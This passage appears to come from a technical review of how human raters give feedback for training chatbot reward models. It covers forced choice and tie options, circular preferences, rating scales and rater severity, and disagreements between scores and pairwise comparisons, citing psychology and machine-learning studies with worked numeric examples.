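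People find this habit hard to drop. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked participants to predict which of two students would get better grades at university. Both students had a score on one shared measure, such as English skills, and each had a score on a measure that the other lacked. Participants relied more on the shared measure, even when they were warned not to or were given the correct answers and rewarded for accuracy. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, ran two online experiments with 954 adults and found that putting attribute values in a common format can change how the other available options influence a choice.

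Raters can probably compare chatbot responses easily on attributes such as the number of steps, the presence of figures and the use of headings. It is harder to compare how respectfully two responses treat a frightened patient. A rater may also consider accuracy the most important quality but find headings much easier to compare. The shopping experiments don't show whether importance or ease of comparison would then affect the choice more.

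### What the reward model infers from the medical answers

Suppose raters see Response A as two units more candid than Response B, and B as two units warmer than A. On reflection, they would weight candour and warmth equally, say 1 each, so the responses should get the same score. But the raters have to choose one. Candour is easy to defend, and figures are easy to spot side by side, so suppose they choose A 84% of the time, the rate among the health experts.

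The score gap in the reward model now has to be about 1.66. If pairs that differ only in warmth have already fixed the weight on warmth at 1, the weight on candour has to be 1.83, because 2 × 1.83 − 2 × 1 = 1.66. This inferred weight is almost twice the one raters would endorse on reflection.

The error also affects predictions about other responses. In a new pair, one response might be 1 unit more candid and the other 1.5 units warmer. With equal weights, the warmer response scores 0.5 higher, and raters should choose it about 62% of the time. With the inferred weights, the candid response scores 0.33 higher, and the model predicts that raters will choose it 58% of the time. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to be blunter with patients than its raters wanted.

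A real reward model's scores can reflect the same trade-off, even though the model doesn't have two labelled weights. If raters thought kindness was the more defensible value, the error would be in the opposite direction.

Instructions can set an even stronger priority. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters saw a reference answer and had to put correctness first. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied. This rule is sensible for checking answers to technical questions, but choices made under it can't show how small an error would have to be before clarity outweighed it.

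### When the rater can't call a tie

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged 148 of 821 pairs (18%) to be "about the same". The researchers had selected the pairs because the responses differed substantially, so ties may well be more common in ordinary data. If a form has no tie option, raters who find two responses about the same still have to choose one.

Suppose 20% of raters prefer A and 80% think the responses are equally good. If the 80% choose at random, A wins 60% of the time and scores 0.4 higher than B. If B is longer and they all choose it for its length, B wins 80% of the time and scores 1.4 higher, although no rater thinks it is better. If raters could mark a tie, the developer could drop those answers or train on them as soft labels of 0.5.

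Shoppers can usually decline to buy. LaPlante (2005), writing for Stanford's business school, described research by Itamar Simonson and a colleague in which explicitly telling people to compare products could push them towards the one they considered less risky, or put them off buying at all. Ravi Dhar and Simonson showed in 2003 that forcing people to choose changes which products they pick. When people could decline, compromise options and options that were average on everything lost a disproportionate share, so forced choice had inflated their popularity. This finding doesn't apply directly to a pair of responses, which has no middle option, but it could matter when raters pick the best of several.

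One argument for forcing a choice is that a tie button lets tired raters avoid the effort of comparing the responses. Krosnick has made a similar argument against "no opinion" options in surveys. A forced choice may also reveal a slight but real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) nevertheless recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. Developers can then track how often raters choose it, since a high rate may mean that an item is ambiguous or the criteria are unclear.

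A single tie button can also hide whether a rater thought both responses were good or both were bad. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared synthetic speech in Indian languages, let raters answer "both good" or "both bad", and so kept some of the information about absolute quality that an ordinary comparison discards. Raters also had to lock in their overall choice before scoring six specific qualities, so that they couldn't revise it to fit the scores.

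### The Moral Machine dispute

The best-known argument about forced choice concerns self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions, people saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident and picked the one the car should choose. The results suggested that people wanted cars to favour some lives over others, such as the young over the old.

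Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that people forced to choose had no way to ask for equal treatment. They had 1,129 people in the US and UK choose which of two groups a car should save, and gave another 1,223 the added option of treating both equally. In the forced version, 87.7% would save women over men, but with the added option, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

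Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who had worked on the Moral Machine, replied that the first two options included the word "kill", while the equality option referred only to treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had tested a less flattering wording in a second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording therefore matters, but it can't explain the result for gender, since 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

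Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who could set a slider for each attribute and leave it in the middle to express equality. The middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, which matched the weak effects in the original experiment, but not for age. By contrast, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally. Users' choices and sliders clearly differed only on social status. Users had tended to save high-status people but said that status shouldn't count. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have made the sliders match those choices more closely than they otherwise would have.

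The two sides are closer on gender than they seem. Gender made little difference in the Moral Machine, which varied several attributes at once. Bigman and Gray's forced question varied only gender, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. A Bradley–Terry model would convert their 87.7% into a score gap of almost 2, although at most 2.1% of people favoured either sex when they could choose equality. Something similar could happen when two chatbot responses differ only in which political party they present more warmly, because raters who want neither party favoured would still have to choose one of the responses.

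### Choices that go in circles

In 1969, Amos Tversky offered people five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each had slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. The odds of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so people tended to take the larger prize. But the difference in odds between the first and last gambles was obvious, and there they took the better odds, which made their preferences circular. Tversky had picked participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not that they are common.

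A rater could do the same with three responses. Response A is the warmest and least accurate, C is the coldest and most accurate, and B is in between on both. If the rater ignores small differences in accuracy, they choose A over B and B over C because they prefer the warmer response. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is too large to ignore, so they choose C over A.

No set of single scores can represent this pattern, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Suppose raters make each of these choices 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each choice then requires a score gap of about 1.4, but the three gaps must add up to zero, since (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if raters had no preference.

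Cycles can also arise when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to forced choices made by language models, treating them as a mixture of several consistent rankings and recovering each one separately. The approach might suit human raters who disagree about what matters, but it would not fit a single rater who ignores small differences.

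*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a more flexible alternative, the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. It compares two lists with a formula whose result changes sign when the responses swap places. This allows cycles. For example, three responses can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each beating the next one clockwise. But a cycle has no best response, so a developer can't simply keep the one with the highest score.

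It is hard to know how much this matters in practice, because many preference datasets lack the comparisons needed to detect a cycle. A cycle involves at least three responses to the same prompt, and a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference compares only two.

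## What does scoring a single response on a scale demand, and what does it distort?

Suppose the rater from the cancer example sees only the reassuring response, with the question "How helpful is this?" and buttons from 1 to 5. The rater has half as much to read, but no second response to compare it with.

The rater reads the response and forms an impression, perhaps that it is kind and accurate but short on facts. Then they choose a standard to compare it with, such as what a good oncologist would say, or the last few responses they scored. Based on that comparison, they decide whether "kind but short on facts" is a 3 or a 4. They then have to score every later response the same way, because otherwise a 4 given after lunch won't mean the same thing as one given before.

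Rating therefore still involves comparison, but from memory. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that someone scoring how positive the word "good" is can't put it below "okay" or above "great". They had people score English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and showed 180 of the items twice, minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases the same person gave a different score the second time, and changes were more common after longer gaps. When the score changed, the average difference was 1.27 points, so most changes were a single point. Chatbot responses are much longer than these items, so they are probably harder to score consistently.

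### Scales that share the name "Likert"

In 1932, the psychologist Rensis Likert measured attitudes by asking people how much they agreed with a series of statements. Strictly, a Likert scale is the whole series, but AI researchers often use the name for any set of ordered options. HelpSteer3-Preference's six options look similar on a screen to HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, but they record a difference between two responses, while HelpSteer2's scale rates a single response.

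On a continuous scale, the rater marks a point on a line. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, distinguish a slider, whose handle has a starting position that may bias the answer, from a visual analogue scale, a blank line that the rater clicks. Kirk and colleagues call the scale in PRISM a visual analogue scale, but it evidently worked like a slider, since the spike of scores at 50 came from people who never moved the handle.

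The researchers hid the numeric score so that participants wouldn't anchor on it or make their scores in one conversation depend on those in another. A rater who knows that the last response got 70 may score the next one as "a bit more than 70". But hiding the score probably also makes it harder for raters to stay consistent on purpose.

Kirk and colleagues chose a continuous scale for PRISM partly because it encourages subjective answers and records how much better one response is than another. Researchers can also convert scores into a ranking, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues accept that scoring is more mentally demanding, which adds noise, and that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Participants received up to four responses to their opening prompt and could compare them while scoring, so PRISM didn't purely test scoring responses in isolation.

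### The same response in weak and strong batches

A rater's standard depends partly on what else they have seen. According to range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, people judge an item by its position between the worst and best items in a set, and by its rank in the set. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, give formulas for both:

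range value = (q − lowest q) / (highest q − lowest q)

frequency value = (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

Here q is the item's subjective value, n is the number of items, and the lowest item has rank 1. Both values run from 0 to 1, and the judgement is a compromise between them. Suppose a rater gives them equal weight and scores a response of quality 60 in three different batches.

| Batch | Qualities in the batch | Range value | Frequency value | Score from 1 to 5 |
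|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 20, 30, 40, **60**, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Mostly strong | 20, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Strong, with no very bad response | 40, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.2 |

Better neighbours cost the response a full point, and replacing the worst neighbour costs it another third of a point.

Birnbaum and Rouvere tested range–frequency theory by asking people how satisfied they would be with a salary, given what others earned for the same work. Satisfaction depended on the salary's rank and on the highest and lowest salaries in the group, and range–frequency was the only one of six theories to fit all the results. People also bring their own context to a judgment. In a 1963 study that Birnbaum and Rouvere describe, children of about ten put middle age at 36, while people in their seventies put it at 49. A rater who uses the newest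 chatbots at home may likewise be harder to impress.

The theory predicts that responses keep their order within a batch, so the harm comes from pooling scores across batches. If the developer assigns responses to batches at random, each one is as likely to appear with strong responses as with weak ones, and the effect is mostly noise. But if one batch comes from an old model and the next from its successor, raters may raise their standard, and the scores will then understate the improvement.

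Comparative judgments seem less vulnerable to the influence of surrounding items. *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) describes an experiment in which de Ridder placed the same images in larger sets with different mixes of quality. The surrounding images had a negligible effect on people's judgments only when they used comparison scales.

### Response styles and whose values count

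Some people use a scale in much the same way whatever the question, which survey researchers call a response style. These styles include acquiescence (a tendency to agree), extreme responding (favoring the ends of the scale), and midpoint responding (favoring the middle). According to *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*, long-term studies find these styles fairly stable in individuals, so collecting more answers from the same people won't remove them.

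Response styles also vary between cultures. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) warn in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* that a gap between two countries' average scores can reflect how people use the options as well as what they think.

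Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements, so it is a bigger concern for PRISM's opening survey than for its ratings of responses. The survey asked people how far they agreed that, for example, it is important for an AI model to be factual. Average agreement was between 86 and 89 out of 100 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness. The same people averaged only 54 on the importance of the model reflecting their values, so acquiescence can't explain all of the high scores.

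Extreme responding, the tendency to use the ends of a scale, can affect any rating. Suppose half the raters prefer candid medical answers, giving them 5 and reassuring answers 1. The other half prefer reassuring answers but stay near the middle, giving them 4 and candid ones 3. Candid answers average 4 and reassuring answers 2.5. Raters are evenly split, yet a reward model trained on these averages would learn a clear preference for candour. If extreme responding is more common in one country, that country's values will count for more. The first group may instead simply care more, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

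### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Suppose that, on a shared scale from 0 to 10, candid answers deserve a 7 and reassuring answers a 6. A strict rater scores everything two points too low, and a lenient rater two points too high. By chance, the strict rater gets most of the candid answers.

| | Scores for candid answers | Scores for reassuring answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 5, 5, 5 | 4 |
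| Lenient rater | 9 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Average | 6 | 7 |

Each rater scored candid answers a point higher than reassuring ones, but the pooled averages put reassuring answers a point ahead.

Subtracting each rater's own average, 4.75 for the strict rater and 8.25 for the lenient one, restores the right order, with candid answers averaging +0.375 and reassuring answers −0.375. But the gap is 0.75 instead of 1, because the strict rater scored better answers on average and the subtraction removes part of that difference too. If the strict rater had seen only candid answers and the lenient rater only reassuring ones, every adjusted score would be zero and the preference would disappear.

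Researchers often also divide by the standard deviation of each rater's scores, which turns them into z-scores. This gives cautious and extreme raters the same spread, but it assumes that they all saw equally varied responses. Subtracting the average treats a low average as a scoring habit, when it may reflect the rater's opinion of the responses. If a chatbot writes poor Greek, Greek raters have good reason to score it low, and normalising their scores would remove that criticism.

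*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) draws on Craig Boutilier's 2003 proof that averaging different people's scores is valid if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and on the score for each. In translation, a developer can come close to this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect version. This is much harder for chatbots because there is no single best answer to, for example, a frightened patient.

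The many-facet Rasch model estimates raters' strictness and the quality of responses together. In a simple version, the odds of a rater giving a score of c + 1 instead of c are:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality − severity − threshold(c)

Severity is the rater's strictness, and the threshold is how hard it is to move up from score c. The model can distinguish a strict rater from one who was given bad responses only if the two scored some of the same responses or are linked through other raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied this kind of correction to human ratings of summaries from OpenAI.

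In *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests chatbots as emotional companions, judge severity changed a ranking, although the judges are AI models. In English, the strictest and most lenient judges were 0.95 points apart, with average scores of around 7.7. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strictest judge. The plain average excluded judges from the same family as the chatbot under test, so Claude Opus 4.8 came first because its own strict scores didn't count against it. It fell to third after a correction for severity and came second in the final ranking, which used a fuller statistical model.

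### When the steps on the scale are unequal

The thresholds in the Rasch model allow some steps on the scale to be larger than others, whereas averaging and the squared-error loss treat all steps as equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of research on computer-generated text in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales assumed equal steps, and only one justified the assumption.

Treating the steps on a scale as equal can reverse a rater's preference. Suppose a rater scores a dangerous medical answer 1 and a harmless but useless one 2, and considers that step much bigger than the rest. To them, the five scores might be worth 0, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A bold style of answer gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages 3 and is worth 4.5. A cautious style gets equal numbers of 2s and 3s, so it averages 2.5 and is worth 6.5. The rater prefers the cautious style, but a reward model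 trained on the scores would score the bold one higher. Converting to z-scores doesn't help, because it shifts and stretches the whole scale and so keeps the steps equal.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can make average scores misleading even when the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose a rater rounds up to the next whole number. One system always produces responses worth 3.0, which score 3. Another produces responses worth 2.1 and 3.1 equally often, which score 3 and 4. The second system's average score is 0.5 higher, even though its responses are worth 0.4 less on average. This can happen only when the true gap is less than one point, but rival systems are often that close. Collecting more scores doesn't fix the problem if raters keep rounding the same way. They recommend continuous scales, which largely avoid rounding. However, a rater may still see a bigger difference between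 10 and 20 than between 80 and 90.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment in which people judged stories by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They expected five results, including that people would prefer each model to the next smaller one. Averaging five-point ratings produced only two, and put the largest model's stories ahead of the human ones. Asking people to estimate how likely they were to prefer one source's stories to another's produced all five. This supports their case against averaging ratings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unequal steps on the scale, because the second method also had people judge whole systems instead of single stories.

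### How many points?

On a short scale, good and excellent responses can both get the top score. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) analysed 3,608 conversations that users had scored from 1 to 5 in a chatbot competition for Amazon's Alexa, and 44% had the top score. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, note that such ratings can't separate the best items from the merely good. This is a particular problem when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several responses (best-of-n), because several of them may be good. In Fageot and colleagues' simulations, combining ratings with comparisons gave better results for a fixed budget when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.

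A wider range of numbers doesn't necessarily make raters more reliable. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores reflect only differences between items. The average of all 12 students' scores had a reliability of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale.

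Those figures are high mainly because each averages 12 people, while a reward model's training data may have only one to five ratings per response. The standard formula for estimating one rater's reliability from a panel's gives about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended chatbot answers, the panel's 0.899 on the 0–5 scale implies only about 0.43 for one student. Students could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the scale's range, not of how many points it offered.

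### Picking the best and worst of four

In best–worst scaling, the rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst instead of giving each one a number. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C beat D. Two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. An item's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

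Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with their nine-point rating scale on 3,207 words and phrases, using the same total number of annotations for each. They repeatedly split the answers into random halves and measured how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations as the rating scale.

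This comparison favors best–worst scaling because each annotation requires reading four items and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure cognitive load. Han and colleagues cite an estimate from another task that best–worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. At that rate, 30% as many annotations would take about 35% more time. Four responses as long as those in HelpSteer3-Preference would also total nearly 7,000 characters, not counting the conversation.

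Han and colleagues looked for a cheaper method that would give similar results. They used repeated best–worst judgements to sort Amazon product reviews into 27 ordered groups. Then, for 100 of the reviews, they collected ten scores per review on each of three scales: seven labelled points, a slider and a blank line. Average scores on each scale correlated at about 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. One person's score had a reliability of 0.74 on both the slider and the labelled points, but 0.64 on the blank line. The slider was also the fastest overall, and its single scores matched the best–worst ranking most closely. Han and colleagues concluded that a slider is good enough for large datasets.

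That conclusion is safer for product reviews than for chatbot responses. Raters can usually tell from a review whether the customer was pleased, so they are mostly recognising someone else's opinion. When Han and colleagues had raters use the slider to score mostly chatbot-written replies in short dialogues, different raters' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3.

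## How often do scores and comparisons disagree, and why?

If a rater gives Response A a 6 and Response B a 4, a developer can reasonably predict that the rater would choose A in a comparison. Under the principle of procedure invariance, such predictions should hold, apart from random slips. About fifty years before anyone tested them on chatbot responses, psychologists showed that they can fail systematically.

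### Preference reversals

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had students choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs. The safe bet had a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The risky bet had a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.85 and $3.93. But students who chose the safe bet often put a higher price on the risky one.

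Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. If they adjust too little, they overprice the bet with the $16 prize, even if they would rather have the near-certain $4.

Random slips would produce some reversals too, so a reversal that repeats is more convincing. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had judged the same two bets three times. Both were worth about 385 points on average. He chose the safer bet every time, but bid 400 points for it each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. He said he was satisfied with his answers. Each format gave a consistent result, so asking him again would not have settled which bet he preferred.

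Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Reversals also occur with ordinary goods. *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences* (O'Donnell, 2019) found that people tended to offer more money for useful products but to choose enjoyable ones.

Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, found that liking ratings predict people's choices better than the prices they say they would pay. Ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses may therefore disagree less than prices and choices do.

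### Dictionaries, alone and side by side

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes the evaluation scale, such as a price or a choice, from the evaluation mode, which is whether people see options together or one at a time. Switching from ratings to comparisons usually changes both.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. To isolate the effect of seeing the options side by side, Hsee showed some students one dictionary and others both, but asked everyone for a price. The website Read the Sequences, which hosts essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the average offers.

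| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

The evidence for a difference between the two dictionaries was weak when each was seen alone (p = 0.1), but there was strong evidence of a change between the two modes (p < 0.001).

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When students see both dictionaries side by side, they can judge the number of entries because one dictionary has twice as many as the other.

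A rating experiment shows how large this effect can be. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's mark in an exam the students had never heard of. Each student saw one mark.

| What students knew about the exam | Rating for a mark of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
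| Marks ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam rated the best mark only 0.7 points above the worst, while those who knew the range rated it 5.3 points above. Those who knew only the average saw marks above it as good and marks below it as bad, and made little distinction between marks on the same side.

Telling people the usual range of an attribute can also remove a reversal. In another of Hsee's experiments, one CD player had less distortion and the other held more discs. When each person saw only one player, the one that held more discs attracted higher offers ($256 against $212), but when people saw both, they offered more for the one with less distortion ($228 against $204). When Hsee told people the usual range of distortion, the player with less distortion attracted higher offers both ways. So people can judge a difficult attribute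 without a comparison if they know what good and bad values look like.

### How the format can change the winner

The same thing could happen with the two sunset explanations. Response A is short and correct, while Response B is more fluent but wrongly says that air scatters red light more strongly than blue. Suppose an expert would score A at 9 out of 10 for accuracy and B at 5, while anyone can see that A deserves a 5 for fluency and B an 8. Suppose also that the rater, on reflection, would weight accuracy at 0.6 and fluency at 0.4.

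Side by side, the rater notices that the explanations contradict each other, looks up the answer and judges their accuracy correctly. Alone, both sound plausible. Suppose the rater then assumes a typical accuracy of 7 and picks up only a quarter of any departure from it:

perceived accuracy = 7 + 0.25 × (true accuracy − 7)

That gives 7.5 for A and 6.5 for B.

| | Response A | Response B | Winner |
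|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 | A |
| Alone | 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.5 | 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.1 | B |

The rater's weights are the same in both rows. If raters detect a share e of the differences in accuracy, A leads by 2.4e − 1.2, so B wins whenever e is below 0.5. Hiring more raters with the same knowledge would only make the developer more confident that B is better.

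Comparison helps here because the two responses contradict each other on a checkable fact. If both made the same mistake, seeing them together would not reveal it. Separate evaluation is also never quite separate in practice. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who judges options one after another can remember the earlier ones, and raters often score dozens of responses in a row.

The side-by-side answer may not always be the better one. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each $500. When they saw both, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Neither answer seems like a mistake, since people may care about both the extra $100 and being treated equally.

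Choices can also depend too much on context. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026, *Management Science*) examine why context affects people's choices more than it affects the prices they state.

For chatbots, whether scores or comparisons work better probably depends on the quality being judged. Most users see only one response, so a slight difference in polish that a rater notices only side by side may not matter to them. But a false statement about a medicine matters even if the user doesn't notice it, which is a good reason to use whichever method exposes it.

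### Five hundred pairs of chatbot responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) seems to be the first direct test of the two formats on language-model responses. It used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from Stanford. Thirteen raters scored each response individually from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal, but were asked to do so sparingly. Both groups were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement.

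Bansal and colleagues had four raters judge each item and pooled the judgments of three in their main analysis. They turned the scores into choices, with the higher score winning and equal scores counting as a tie. These choices disagreed with the actual comparisons in 59.4% of pairs, and most of the disagreements involved ties.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
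| Both favour the same response | 27.3% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

(The shares add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding.)

Both formats yielded a winner in 41.5% of pairs. The winners differed in 34% of those pairs, or 14% of all pairs.

Rounding causes some of the ties. In the examples that Bansal and colleagues print, the pooled score is the average of three scores, rounded to a whole number, so responses averaging 4.67 and 5.33 both get a 5. Scores also bunch together because most responses look decent on their own, and about 80% of the responses in this study scored above 4. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar problem with AI judges, which score single responses generously and produce many ties.

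But the coarseness of the scores can't explain all the disagreement. In 17.5% of pairs, the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. These pairs make up more than half of the ties in the comparisons.

Raters' explanations suggest that the two formats sometimes draw attention to different things. Bansal and colleagues collected explanations for 50 instructions, again from separate groups of raters. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling". Neither of the two responses followed it. Raters who scored the longer response alone gave it 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules it broke. The shorter response got 4, 4 and 5. But two of the three raters who compared the responses chose the longer one, and one said it "manages to make a riddle out of it".

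Here, scoring a response on its own made raters check the instructions, while comparing two responses led them to favor the livelier one. Bansal and colleagues also mention a case that went the other way, in which raters gave a denser response a higher score but put accuracy first in the comparison. A few examples can't establish which pattern is more common, and the overall counts don't help because "Response 1" and "Response 2" are arbitrary labels. To find out, a researcher would have to sort the reversals by length, accuracy or some other quality.

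### How much can be put down to format?

Raters disagree even when they answer the same question, so some of the inconsistency would have occurred without a change of format. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same rates of ties and wins for each response would have matched in about 33% of pairs, and the observed match rate of 40.6% is not far above that. Agreement this low could mean that the formats measure different things, or just that both sets of labels are noisy.

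To measure how noisy the comparisons were, Bansal and colleagues checked the fourth rater's comparison against the majority of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. The 40.6% agreement between the formats doesn't include these half points. With them, it is 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%, so the scores matched the comparisons about as well as one comparing rater matched the others.

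The format may still have had an effect. The 62.7% is the agreement between one person and a panel of three, while the 63.1% is the agreement between two panels. Panels are steadier than individuals, so if the format made no difference, two panels should have agreed more often than a panel and an individual. The study didn't have a second panel compare the same pairs, so we can't know how much more often.

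Noise alone could also produce about this many reversals. Suppose the format makes no difference and each panel, when it picks a winner, picks the better response 78% of the time. The panels would then contradict each other in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 34%, of the pairs where both pick a winner, which is the rate Bansal and colleagues found. For comparison, individual participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted or changed 32% of their own comparisons after three days. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified people struggled to keep their preferences consistent when the responses were complex and good.

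Bansal and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which three raters they pooled. Across four random draws, the inconsistency rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. The 59% rate is therefore repeatable, but every draw contained much the same amount of noise, so the check doesn't show what caused the inconsistency. They also found that inconsistent pairs were closer in quality. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the average gap in scores was 1.58 points when the formats agreed and 1.28 when they disagreed. This fits either explanation, since random slips and a shift in attention would both mostly affect close pairs.

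In another test, raters used the same seven-point scale but scored both responses together. In 58% of pairs, these scores implied a different preference from the original, separate scores. The change from scores to choices can't explain this, because raters made no choices. Seeing the responses together may have changed the scores, as Hsee's theory predicts, but any two rounds of scoring might also disagree this often. Repeating the separate scoring would have shown how often the implied preferences differ when the format stays the same.

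Tests of AI judges offer some evidence that noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was also inconsistent in 58% of pairs, even at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. GPT-4 was inconsistent in 50%. But a language model can respond to the wording of a prompt in ways that people don't, so these results are only a weak guide to human raters.

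In HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, the same raters both scored and compared the responses. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. In 93.4% of strong preferences, the scores differed by three or four points. But when two responses had the same score, raters still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues' design probably understates the effect of format, because raters saw both responses while scoring and then chose between them with their scores fresh in mind. The study also averaged the answers and removed outliers. Bansal and colleagues' design overstates the effect, because it changed the people as well as the format. For raters who see one response at a time, the effect is probably somewhere in between. Nearly half of all pairs involve a tie in only one format, and ordinary noise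 could account for the reversals, so the 59% shouldn't be read as the share of preferences that depend on how the developer asks.

### Each format favours models trained on it

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format affects the trained model. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce 24,600 scores and 46,500 comparisons, because human labels on that scale would have cost too much, and trained one reward model on each set. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both formats.

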